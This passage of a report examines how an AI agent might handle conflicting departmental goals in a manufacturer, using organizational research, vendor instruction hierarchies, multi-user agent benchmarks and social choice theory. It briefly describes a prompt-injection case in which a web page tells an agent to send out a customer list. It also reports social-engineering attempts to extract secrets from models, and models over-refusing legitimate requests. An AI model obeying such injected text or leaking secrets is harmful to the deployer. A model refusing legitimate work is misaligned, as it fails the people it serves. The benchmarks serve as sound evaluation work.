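An agent that maximizes a weighted sum would not choose this rotation. The weighted score of a mix is the average of the scores of the policies in it, so a mix cannot score higher than its best policy. With equal weights on the 0-to-1 scales, the rotation scores 0.53 and policy C scores 0.56. The agent would therefore keep policy C, and growth would stay at 3%.

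The obvious reply is that the rotation can be discovered without a conflict. A planner who knows the three levels and is allowed to mix policies can search for a suitable schedule directly.

| Share of time on A / B / C | Sales growth | Bad debt | Schedule changes per month | Level missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 7.7% | 2.3% | 5.3 | None |
| 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 7.8% | 1.7% | 7.2 | Schedule changes |
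| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 7.5% | 3.0% | 3.5 | None |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 5.9 | None |

Several schedules pass, and the planner can pick one with much higher growth than the equal rotation. If complaints set the schedule instead, the firm would divide its time into equal thirds only by luck. If Credit complained so persistently that the firm spent two-thirds of its time on B, as in the second row, the factory would average 7.2 changes a month and Production would miss its level. The arithmetic therefore supports a planned rotation but not one driven by complaints.

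The planner still has much less to settle than someone setting weights. The departments must agree on their three levels and the averaging period, but they need not say how many schedule changes a point of growth is worth. The planner faces that question only when choosing among schedules that pass, since the third row is easier on the factory and the fourth brings in more business. Averages also hide bad months. If the factory physically cannot handle nine changes, a quiet month later does not help. Customers may also object to terms that keep changing.

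### Simulated firms with too many goals

Rotation has also done well in simulations of much larger problems. Ethiraj and Levinthal tested Jensen's claim that managers with several goals end up confused and without purpose. Firms seemed to survive with far more goals than that. Ethiraj and Levinthal quote the management scholar Marshall Meyer, who had found that fifty or sixty top-level measures were common.

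Their simulated firm makes 24 yes-or-no decisions, divided among four departments, and has between one and eight goals. Every decision contributes a random amount between 0 and 1 to each goal, so the goals are unrelated on average, and the firm starts with a performance of about 0.5. In each period, one department tries reversing one decision. It keeps the change only if some goal improves and none gets worse, because Ethiraj and Levinthal assume that people cannot add up gains and losses on different goals. The results are averages over 250 runs of 250 periods each.

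With one goal, performance rose to about 0.66. With two it reached only 0.58, and with eight the firm stayed where it had started. When the decisions do not affect one another, a short calculation gives the same figures. A change has an even chance of improving any one goal, so its chance of improving all of *G* goals is (1/2)^*G*. A change that does improve a goal improves it by 1/3 on average. Final performance should therefore be close to

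0.5 + (1/3) × (1/2)^*G*

which is 0.67 for one goal, 0.58 for two and 0.50 for eight. With eight goals only one change in 256 passes, and the firm has just 24 changes to try. Ethiraj and Levinthal found the same pattern when they made the decisions depend on one another. Their managers were not confused, as Jensen had predicted, but stuck with the status quo.

Ethiraj and Levinthal then tried three ways of giving managers only some of the goals. The whole firm could pursue one goal throughout, each department could have its own goals, or the whole firm could pursue one goal at a time and switch at intervals. Their real-world example of switching is Komatsu, the Japanese maker of earth-moving equipment. Its chief executive concentrated on quality in the early 1960s, then on costs, then on expansion abroad, then on costs again, and in the early 1980s on a wider range of products.

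All three methods did better than pursuing every goal at once. With four goals they did about equally well, and with eight, dividing the goals among departments worked best. Rotation did better than sticking to one goal when the goals conflicted, and its advantage grew as the departments' decisions became more interdependent, as they are with the manufacturer's order terms. But each switch caused a sharp drop in overall performance, because progress on the new goal undid some of the progress on the old one. Firms that switched too often had no time to recover.

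These results depend on the assumption that nobody can combine the goals into one score. Ethiraj and Levinthal acknowledge that without it the problem would be trivial and many of their findings would not hold. In the calculation above, with eight equally important goals and independent decisions, a firm that pursued one goal and ignored the other seven would reach about 0.52, whereas a firm that adopted every change that raised the average would reach about 0.56. An AI agent can compute such an average easily. The simulation is therefore evidence that human managers benefit from partial goals, and against letting every goal veto every change, but it has little bearing on an agent that has been given weights. Ethiraj and Levinthal also assumed that all the managers want the same things for the firm, so studying rivalry between departments would require a different model.

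### Insurers and airlines

Studies of firms show that managers take goals in turn, and that some goals usually come first. In *A behavioral theory of firm growth*, Greve (2008) examined general insurance companies, which he expected to judge their size against other firms. Companies grew more when they were smaller than they aspired to be, especially if they were already meeting their performance goals. In a working paper on the same industry, Eling, Jia and Schaper found that insurers that initially put profitability before growth were more likely to end up with both. The order may not have caused the success, since well-run companies may find it easier to put profit first. Still, the finding gives a firm that rotates its goals some reason to consider which one to pursue first.

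Gaba and Greve's study of airlines, mentioned earlier, has the most detailed figures. They combined airlines' fleet records with records of accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly, and looked at whether airlines then sold aircraft. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, low-profit airlines with better-than-average safety records increased their aircraft sales by 55% after such an accident, while high-profit airlines with similar records increased theirs by 29%. Among airlines with worse records, the less profitable ones were 50% more likely to sell than the more profitable ones. Hostile press coverage of an aircraft model also made less profitable airlines more likely to sell.

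Nobody at these airlines had to decide how much profit a given reduction in risk was worth. The threat to the company's survival made safety the top priority, which supports leaving the order of goals open. But the airlines sold aircraft in response to an accident, and the figures do not show whether the sales prevented another.

Research on accidents is less reassuring. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied large commercial airlines in the United States from 1990 to 2007 and found that the risk of an accident was highest when an airline was very close to its financial target, and fell as results moved away from the target in either direction (BYU News, *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*). One possible explanation is that decision makers near their profit target pay less attention to safety without realizing it (Dawn, 2015).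 Accidents are so rare that an airline can neglect safety for a long time before any figure falls short. Under sequential attention, an organization returns to a neglected goal when results fall short, so an airline may not return to safety until after a crash.

### When power decides

A coalition that leaves its conflicts open still has to act, and the more powerful members often decide how. Levinthal and Pham (2024), in *Bringing Politics Back In*, simulated a firm with three divisions, each serving its own market. The divisions share two strategic choices, a policy such as which core technology to invest in and a performance measure such as growth or net income. Each division then adjusts seven policies of its own to fit. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much the divisions have at stake in the choice of measure. At 0 the choice makes no systematic difference to them, and at 1 any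 division the measure does not suit is bound to do badly.

They compared two ways of choosing the strategy. In the political version, each division supports the strategy that suits it, and its support counts in proportion to its share of the firm's results. In the other, a leader with no interests of their own picks the strategy that looks best for the whole firm, given what the divisions are currently doing.

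The leader did better than politics as long as the markets stayed the same size. Politics did worst when conflict was high. When conflict was set above 0.5, the firm's random starting measure was still in place at the end about 85% of the time. Divisions that the measure favored reported better results, gained influence, and used that influence to keep the measure.

Levinthal and Pham then let one market grow until it made up more than 90% of the total. This time the political firm did better than the leader, provided that conflict was low to moderate. The best time to change strategy was when the divisions disadvantaged by the old one reached half of the firm's total market. With conflict set below 0.4, the political firm changed when those divisions reached 60 to 65%, while the leader waited until they had passed 75%. By then all the divisions had arranged their own policies around the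 old strategy, so a leader adding up everyone's gains and losses saw large losses from a change. In the political firm, a rising coalition needed only enough influence to win. With conflict above 0.5, the leader did better again because the powerful divisions had become too hard to dislodge.

This is qualified support for open conflict. Every contest in the model ends with the winners imposing their strategy, and the firm benefited because influence moved towards the division whose market was growing. When Levinthal and Pham gave each division an equal vote instead, the firm coped with change much worse than under either politics or the leader. When they removed the divisions' freedom to adjust their own policies, the leader did better at every level of conflict. Politics helped by breaking up arrangements that had become too comfortable, and a firm without that problem would gain nothing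 from it.

In real organizations, power may follow results less closely than this. Levinthal and Pham quote the organization theorists Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, who observed in 1978 that a dominant coalition can shape an organization's rules, roles and information systems to keep itself in control. If Sales persuaded the manufacturer to leave bad debt out of the monthly report, Credit would have trouble showing that its level had been missed and might never get its turn in the rotation.

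### Talk, action and vague promises

The Swedish organization theorist Nils Brunsson described another way a conflict can look open when it is not. In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) he argued that organizations facing incompatible demands can satisfy some with talk, others with formal decisions and others with action. Talking in favor of one demand can even make it easier to act on an opposing one. The manufacturer might publish a commitment to a calm factory, appoint a committee on scheduling, and keep accepting the rush orders Sales wants. Brunsson did not simply condemn this, since an organization that could say only what it was doing might lose the support of groups it needs, or stop stating ideals it cannot yet live up to. But accepting the rush orders in effect settles the conflict against Production, and the published commitment makes that harder to see.

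Eisenberg himself raised a similar objection to vague wording. He wrote that strategic ambiguity preserves privileged positions, because people tend to give those they already trust the benefit of the doubt, and because a vague statement is easy to deny later. Whoever handles the daily cases also decides what the wording means. If the sales manager approves orders under the policy of treating customers "responsibly", the credit manager can't point to a broken promise.

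Defenders of open conflict can answer that the powerful would also write the weights. A department that loses a case under a vague policy can at least try again next month, whereas formal weights would make it lose similar cases as a rule. This holds only while the weaker department has some means of winning. It needs its own figures, a place in the discussion, and something the others would miss if it stopped cooperating.

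### Which conflicts to keep open

The evidence favors keeping a conflict open when decisions recur and their effects can be reversed, each side can see early that its goal is slipping, and influence can still shift between them. Order terms meet these conditions fairly well. The manufacturer can check all three figures every month, and a month with too many schedule changes does no lasting harm. It should rotate which goal gets priority on a planned schedule, slowly enough for each policy to take effect.

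Conflicts over how to measure performance are riskier to leave open than conflicts over policy. In Levinthal and Pham's simulation, all three divisions came to prefer the same shared policy nearly 80% of the time, because each could adjust its own work to fit. They could not adjust to an unfavorable measure in the same way, and when conflict was high, the measure that came first usually stayed. So a firm that wants its departments to keep arguing over order terms has reason to decide in advance that the monthly report will include every department's figure.

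Averaging also fails for irreversible harms. An airline cannot make up for a crash with two safe years, and the manufacturer cannot recover from a month in which unpaid invoices bankrupt it, so the firm needs a limit that holds at all times, whichever department's turn it is. Credit might accept bad debt of 4% for part of the year provided it never exceeds, say, 8%. The three departments can agree on that limit while still disagreeing about how much bad debt to accept below it.

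## The case for following the chain of authority

Most employees could not say how their firm weighs bad debt against sales growth, and few of them need to. They know whom they work for, and when two instructions clash they can usually find out whose takes priority. The companies that train AI models have built much the same idea into their agents. On this view, an agent does not need to know what the organization wants, only who has the authority to instruct it. The manufacturer's agent would apply policy C because the chief executive chose it. It would do so whether the chief executive had weighed the three goals, given in to the factory or chosen at random.

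### Authority without agreement

In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon wrote that employees accept a superior's authority when they let the superior's decision guide what they do without judging its merits. They do this only within limits, known as the *zone of acceptance*, an idea Simon adapted from Barnard. A clerk will file invoices by date or by customer, whichever the boss prefers, but will probably refuse to forge one.

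Simon added an economic argument in 1951. An employer often cannot tell in advance which task will be most useful, so it can be better off hiring someone who will accept any of a range of orders, and choosing the order later, than buying one specified service now. An obedient agent is useful for the same reason to a firm that has not settled its goals. The firm can order policy C this month and policy B the next without writing a formula that covers both.

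An AI agent also has something like a zone of acceptance. Its vendor sets most of the limits through training, whereas an employee's limits depend on pay, conscience and other job offers. In Foster's account, the agents that declined to offer the lowest acceptable wage did so because it fell outside their zone.

Company law establishes who is at the top of the chain. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the statute places a corporation's business under the direction of its board. The directors normally decide by majority vote at a meeting, and a single director cannot decide for the company alone. The board appoints officers, who run the business from day to day and delegate further. Shareholders elect the directors but generally cannot order them to adopt a particular policy. Courts rarely overturn a business decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate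 information and without a personal interest in it.

One can therefore establish what a company has decided even when its directors want different things. Like the departments that approved one large order, the directors may vote for policy C for different reasons, and the company then has a policy but no single objective behind it.

Following the chain of authority spares the manufacturer much of the work that explicit weights require. Sales can keep disagreeing with a ruling while the agent carries it out, and a credit manager who dislikes policy A at least knows who chose it. Someone is also accountable for the result, which partly addresses Jensen's complaint about managers who can justify anything.

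### How vendors rank instructions

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and at its core is a *chain of command*. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that every instruction has an authority level, and that when instructions conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. From highest to lowest, the levels are root, system, developer, user and guideline, where "developer" means roughly what this report calls the deployer. Root and system rules are mostly prohibitions. For example, neither deployers nor users can lift the rule against helping someone make a bomb. Guidelines are defaults on matters such as tone, and a hint from the user is enough to override them. If a user asks to be roasted, the model should generally do it, because the policy against abuse ranks below the user's request.

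OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it deliberately does not give its models that objective, because it does not want them to pursue it autonomously. If it trained them to obey only the instructions that it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A manufacturer could similarly say that its agent should do what the person with authority asked and leave the pursuit of prosperity to the firm.

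In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

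Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also distinguishes the company, the "operators" who deploy a model, and the users. Claude is meant to trust them in roughly that order, from most to least, but the order is not strict because users have some protections that an operator cannot remove. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, observes that the document generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of those of operators and users.

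The constitution also allows users to have different areas of authority. If an operator tells the model that one user is in charge of designing a project and another of allocating its resources, the model should take instructions from each in their own area. The constitution likens this to the norms of complex human organizations, but such organizations often leave it unclear where one manager's area ends and another's begins, so the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds.

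Neither vendor ranks the people inside a deployer's organization. The manufacturer's sales, credit and production managers may all be users of the same agent, so the manufacturer has to rank them itself, usually in the deployer's instructions.

### Twelve levels of authority

An *instruction hierarchy* ranks the sources of instructions, and the agent follows the higher source whenever two conflict. Unlike a set of weights, it lets no amount of objection from below outweigh an order from above. If the chief executive mildly prefers quick delivery and the factory urgently warns against it, the agent promises quick delivery.

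Vendors use these hierarchies partly for security. A web page that an agent reads may contain text telling it to send out the customer list, and the agent should rank that text below its user's request. A few levels are enough for this. But Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, point out that levels are assigned by type of message, so all users have the same rank, even if some are administrators of a group chat and others are ordinary members. They propose tagging each instruction with a numerical rank, and built ManyIH-Bench to test whether models can follow these ranks.

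The test has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of authority. In 427 of them, the model gets a small programming problem and 12 style instructions, many of which conflict. For example, one might require indentation by two spaces, another by four and a third by tabs. Zhang and colleagues assigned each instruction a rank at random, and the model must write working code that follows the highest-ranked instruction on each point of style. The other 426 tasks add conflicting demands to the instructions of 46 real-world agents. A model passes a task only if it satisfies every instruction that should take precedence.

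Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of thirteen models from early 2026, passed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, although its predecessor GPT-5 had scored above 99% on tests with two levels. The smallest model listed, Qwen3.5-4B, passed 4.1%. Zhang and colleagues also varied the programming tasks, from 6 levels with no conflicts to 12 levels with up to 11 conflicts, while keeping the number of winning instructions the same. Accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points, depending on the model.

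These scores understate how often models meet individual constraints, because a model passes a task only if it meets every winning constraint. The tasks based on real-world agents have about 13 winning constraints each, so a model that met each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 51% of the tasks (0.95¹³). More reasoning also raises scores considerably. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 15.5% with no reasoning and 60.9% at its high reasoning setting.

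Another result is more worrying for a firm that wants to rely on ranks. Zhang and colleagues changed the numbers in the tags by up to three without changing their order, so the same instructions still took priority. GPT-5.4's result still changed, from pass to fail or the reverse, on 16.4% of the programming tasks. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, but a firm needs an agent that follows the same order of authority whatever numbers express it.

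### Requests from several colleagues

ManyIH-Bench ranks instructions about such things as quotation marks, whereas *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ranks people. Its test, Muses-Bench, covers 26 models and uses invented employees with authority levels from 1 to 10. Chief executives and other top officers have level 9 or 10, vice presidents 8, managers 6 and interns 1. In a typical conflict, the chief executive wants to halt development of new models and announce this to the company, while an engineer wants to continue and post updates on a personal blog.

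In 304 scenarios with two to ten users, the model lists which requests it accepts and which it refuses. Yang and colleagues score the list with F1, which penalizes the model both for accepting requests it should refuse and for refusing requests it should accept. If a model should accept four requests, and accepts three of those plus one it should have refused, its score is 2 × 3 / (4 + 4), or 75%. In a separate set of scenarios, they measure how fully the model carries out the instructions that should prevail.

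| Model | Choosing which requests to honor (F1) | Carrying them out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 96.9 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.1 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8 | 29.8 |

*Selected results from Muses-Bench, in percent.*

The strongest models can evidently apply a stated hierarchy of colleagues. Newer models do not always do it better. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5 on choosing which requests to honor, while its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 57.1. GPT-5.2 missed more than half of the requests it could have honored together. An agent that did the same would turn down work from the credit manager even though the chief executive had no objection to it.

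Models carried out instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted than when they were compatible. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6-Sol, from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3 and from 86% to 62% for Claude-Haiku-4.5. Conflict may not explain the whole drop, because the instructions in the conflict scenarios may also have been harder. Yang and colleagues reran those scenarios on four older models, keeping only a top-ranking user's request. If rival requests had caused the errors, removing them should have helped. Two weaker models improved, by 5.8 and 11.0 points, but GPT-5.2 barely changed and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 did worse.

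Describing the hierarchy more fully did not reliably improve accuracy either. Adding a register of everyone's identity, role and authority and an explicit procedure for conflicts raised one model's accuracy by 7.3 points and lowered another's by 5.8. The changes for the other two models were within the margin of error.

Authority in a firm often follows responsibility more than rank. The manufacturer might let its credit manager make the final decision on credit, even against a vice president of sales. Yang and colleagues tested whether models could handle this by giving the highest authority to the most junior person, often an intern, and telling the model that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four models performed as well as before. Claude-Sonnet-4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, so it seems to have relied partly on job titles.

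To follow a rule about whom to obey, an agent also has to know who is speaking. In another part of Muses-Bench, the model guards a confidential resource that only listed people may see, while other people try to get access by falsely claiming authorization, applying pressure or using role-play. Claude-Sonnet-5 withheld the secrets from 99.7% of unauthorized users in the first round of conversation but from only 91.1% by the tenth. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9% on this measure, but gave authorized users what they were entitled to only 60.4% of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that a firm needs to check authorization outside the model instead of relying on the prompt.

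Agents make similar mistakes when they have one principal and the other person is an outsider. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces PrincipalBench, which tests agents in this situation. In one case, an agent sells a used car for an owner who will accept $12,000 but does not want the buyer to know it. The agent can fail by revealing the figure, giving in to an ultimatum, or refusing to summarize the owner's own notes for the owner. Of thirteen models, nine failed in at most about 20% of runs. Three failed in 53.6% to 75.3%, mostly because they refused legitimate requests, and adding seven loyalty rules to the prompt did not make those three perform as well as the others.

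The manufacturer's agent would need this kind of loyalty when a customer haggles over credit. Inside the firm, it is harder to tell who counts as an outsider. If Sales briefs the agent and the credit manager then asks it how much risk Sales would accept, the question comes from a colleague who has a right to the information but is also a rival in the negotiation.

Yang and colleagues fixed the hierarchy in advance, so the high scores on their benchmark show that good models can follow a hierarchy that somebody has already worked out. They call the hierarchy a parameter of the benchmark and "not a recommendation". In real use, they want authority to come from explicit, auditable policies on ownership, delegation and consent, and they want users to be able to contest the agent's decisions. They warn that encoding seniority alone could reinforce existing imbalances of power.

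### Who can rule on the order terms

Suppose the chief executive has told the agent to use policy C for all new orders until further notice. When the sales manager asks the agent to give a promising customer open credit, it declines and cites that instruction. Nobody has had to assign weights to the departments' goals, and the departments can keep lobbying the chief executive. The case for following authority is strongest in situations like this, and many of an agent's daily tasks are probably similar.

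If there is no ruling and the three managers, who are peers, each tell the agent to use a different policy, ranking them by authority can't settle the conflict. The prompt in Muses-Bench tells the model to follow the higher authority in a conflict and to satisfy everyone otherwise, but it has no rule for a conflict between equals. In ManyIH-Bench, the later instruction wins such a conflict. At the manufacturer, this rule would make the order terms depend on which manager wrote last, so each would have a reason to keep resending their instruction.

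The firm could give each manager authority over one area, as Anthropic's constitution envisages. Credit would decide how customers pay, and Production would decide when they get their goods. If Credit forbids open credit, that rules out policy A, and if Production forbids rush orders, that rules out policy B. Policy C is then the only one left, even though it misses the growth Sales needs and nobody decided that growth mattered least. If the firm had treated order terms as part of selling, Sales would have chosen A. Dividing up authority can thus settle the conflict in effect, so the departments have as much reason to fight over the division as over a set of weights.

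Rulings can also be too vague to follow. A chief executive who, like March's broker, has to keep three departments content may well say "Go for growth, but be sensible about credit." To work out what the chief executive would consider sensible, the agent needs some idea of how he or she weighs growth against bad debt. Following authority was supposed to spare the agent from having to infer an objective, but the agent still has to infer the chief executive's instead of the firm's.

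OpenAI's revised Model Spec limits how far a model may go in answering it. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, a model that follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they did not anticipate, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines their agency. The model may raise consequences that someone has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. By that standard, the manufacturer's agent could draft order terms for the chief executive to approve, but could not infer from the word "sensible" how much weight to give bad debt and act on that inference as if it were an order.

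Two superiors may also disagree. The finance director tells the agent to keep bad debt below 3%, and the operations director tells it to fill the factory's idle weeks, but the agent can fill them only by selling to customers who might not pay. Simon discussed this problem for human employees in a 1946 article on the proverbs of administration. The traditional rule was that every employee should have exactly one boss. Simon objected that organizations also want specialists to direct the parts of the work they understand. For instance, if an accountant in a school department could take orders only from an educator, the finance department could not directly tell the accountant how to do the accounting.

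Simon thought the rule was more defensible in a weaker form, which lets an employee take orders from several people as long as there is one identifiable person to obey when those orders conflict. He conceded that this version solves fewer problems, because it leaves open how an organization should divide authority. The manufacturer could follow it by naming the chief executive to resolve conflicting orders. The agent would then know whom to ask, but the chief executive would still have to decide.

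### Sending the conflict upwards

Defenders of the chain can reply that in all these cases, when nobody with enough authority has given a clear ruling, the agent can escalate the question until it reaches someone who outranks everyone involved. The revised Model Spec already moves toward this by having the model seek clarification where needed. A company's board is the last resort, so in principle every question has a final decision-maker.

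Following the chain of authority burdens superiors with conflicts they could previously leave alone. Suppose the agent handles 600 orders a month and departments' instructions conflict on 5% of them. The chief executive then gets 30 questions a month. Before the agent arrived, a sales clerk and a credit clerk probably settled most of these conflicts by telephone, trading favors, and the chief executive never heard about them.

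Busy executives will be tempted to answer all 30 questions with one general rule, such as "Credit decides." That would settle the conflict after all, perhaps prematurely, because the chief executive chose the rule to get through the questions quickly and Sales never agreed to it. Ruling case by case avoids this but leaves a written record. After a year, anyone with access to the 360 rulings could estimate how much weight the chief executive gives each department, much as Foster and Rawski estimated the weights behind their model's choices, and might also find that the rulings contradict one another. Advocates of explicit weights would welcome this exposure, but an executive who has kept the peace by promising different things to different people would not.

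The chief executive can also decline to answer and tell the departments to settle the matter themselves. Human staff would know what to do with that reply, but the agent still faces three departments of equal rank that disagree, and a customer is waiting. If the agent holds disputed orders until it gets a ruling, Sales loses business every day, and if it accepts them in the meantime, Credit and Production bear the consequences. An agent that follows the chain of authority therefore needs an instruction for when nobody above it will decide, and whoever writes that instruction decides those cases.

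## The case for combining members' preferences by a rule

If nobody in authority will decide the order terms, the manufacturer can ask Sales, Credit and Production what they want and combine their answers. Some people think it should do this even when the chief executive is willing to decide. In their view, an organization is nothing more than its members, so it should compute its agent's objective from theirs, by a rule they can all accept. The members then need to agree only on a procedure, not on how much a schedule change matters. That may be easier, because they do not yet know which decisions will go against them.

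*Social choice theory* is the mathematical study of rules for combining individual preferences into a group decision. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys its growing use in work on training AI models. Most of the theory's results concern voters or society at large, but they apply equally to three departments.

### Three departments vote

Suppose each department ranks the policies by the one figure it is responsible for.

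| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | A | B | C |
| Credit | B | C | A |
| Production | C | A | B |

Sales and Production prefer policy A to policy B, Sales and Credit prefer B to C, and Credit and Production prefer C to A. Whichever policy the firm adopts, two of the three departments would rather switch to the same alternative.

The firm could hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining policy in the second. If it starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. The policy left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the voting order chooses the policy. The firm that answered complaints one at a time cycled through the same policies in the opposite direction, so two departments opposed each switch.

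Cycles require a particular pattern of disagreement. If three voters ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (1 in 18) would produce a cycle. Cycles become more common as the number of options grows, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that they are almost certain at a large enough scale under one model of random preferences.

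The *Borda count* avoids cycles by awarding points. With three options, a first choice earns two points, a second choice one and a third choice none. Each of the manufacturer's policies gets three points, so they tie. A different points system would also produce a tie. Replacing A with B, B with C and C with A throughout the table gives the same three rankings under different department names, so a rule that favors no department and no policy has no basis for picking a policy. Whatever breaks the tie, such as a chair's casting vote or a preference for the policy already in force, then decides the order terms.

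### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond these two rules. He considered rules that turn members' rankings of three or more options into a single ranking for the group, whatever the members' rankings happen to be. Three conditions seem reasonable for such a rule:

- If every member prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
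- No member is a dictator, whose preferences prevail whatever the others want.

Arrow showed that no rule that always produces a ranking meets all three conditions. Majority votes on pairs of options meet them but can produce a circle instead of a ranking. The Borda count always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, but breaks the condition about pairs. Suppose Production proposes a policy E, a slightly worse copy of C that every department ranks just below C. With four options, the points run from three to zero, so C now gets 6, B gets 5, A gets 4 and E gets 3. Adding E breaks the tie in Production's favor. It also puts B ahead of A, although every department still ranks those two in the same order as before.

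Following the chain of authority escapes the problem by accepting a dictator in Arrow's sense, since the chief executive's ranking becomes the firm's.

A less drastic way to avoid cycles works when each member has an ideal point on a single scale and likes options less the further they are from it. Suppose the only question is how many days customers get to pay, and Credit wants 15, Production 30 and Sales 60. Production and Sales prefer 30 to any lower number, Credit and Production prefer it to any higher one, and no cycle can arise. The manufacturer could split its order terms into single numbers and vote on each, but the combined results might be a package that no department would have chosen.

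### Harsanyi's theorem

Rankings omit how strongly people feel. The economist John Harsanyi (1955) used people's preferences among gambles, which provide more information. Suppose Sales is indifferent between policy B for certain and a gamble with a 56% chance of A and a 44% chance of C. On a scale where A is worth 1 to Sales and C is worth 0, B must be worth 0.56.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that each member values a gamble at the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and that the group does the same. It also assumes that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. The group's utility *u*₀ must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

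*u*₀ = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*

The indifference assumption means that the group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities. Because a gamble averages everyone's utilities in the same way, this dependence must be linear, so the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that this conclusion holds approximately when the assumptions nearly hold.

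The theorem seems to support using a single score, but it does not supply the weights. *Measure of Morality* (2025) explains that a person's choices among gambles fix their utilities only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. Doubling all of Production's utilities and halving its weight leaves the group's choices the same, and nothing Production does can show which version is right. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until somebody decides how a unit for Production compares with a unit for Sales. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) adds conditions under which the weights must be equal, but the members would have to accept those conditions too.

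If each department's utility rises linearly with its own figure, the 0-to-1 scores calculated for the three policies are the kind of utilities Harsanyi meant. The three sets of weights, which favored Sales, Credit and Production, are then all consistent with his theorem, and they select policies A, B and C respectively.

### Weights that follow the better forecaster

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the members agree about probabilities. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) ask what an agent should do when its principals disagree about them, and mention office software controlled jointly by a team as one application. They look for a *Pareto-optimal* policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. Each principal judges the policies by their own expectations before the agent starts work.

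In their example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan, which is in effect a bet on the color. A robot that maximizes a sum of their values with fixed weights will not follow that plan. If each person has less than two-thirds of the weight, the robot splits every cake, and if one has more than two-thirds, that person gets every cake.

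Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent must instead shift its weights as it learns. It multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal had assigned to what the agent observed. Suppose the manufacturer's agent begins with equal weights on Sales and Credit. Sales believes 90% of new customers will pay their bills, while Credit believes 60% will.

| What the agent observes | Weight on Sales | Weight on Credit |
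|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First customer pays | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Second customer pays | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Third customer defaults | 0.36 | 0.64 |

After the first payment, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, or 0.60 and 0.40 when rescaled to add up to 1. The default lowers Sales's weight by more than the two payments had raised it, because Sales had given a default only a 10% chance.

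Any sensible manager would trust Credit's forecasts more after the default. The agent also gives more weight to Credit's preferences, even in decisions unrelated to unpaid bills. Both departments could agree to this at the outset because each expected its forecasts to be proved right.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind and had it cross a grid towards one of two goals. One principal wanted goal 1 and believed every move would succeed, while the other wanted goal 2 and believed a fifth of moves would fail. When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. In a second run, the first move failed, and the weight on the principal who had ruled out failure dropped to zero. Because the agent updates weights by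 multiplying them, a weight of zero can never recover. Under this rule, a sales manager who insisted that a customer could never default would lose all influence after one default.

The losing side might not stay in the arrangement. Desai and colleagues estimated what each principal would expect from the agent as the run went on, and the second principal's expectations fell sharply once the agent changed course. The proof also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Sales and Credit may never have compared their records, in which case they should do that before betting. Departments can also influence the results they forecast. For example, Sales could protect its weight by signing up only the safest customers for a few months. Critch and Russell leave for future work the cases where principals keep some control.

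### Reasons to misreport

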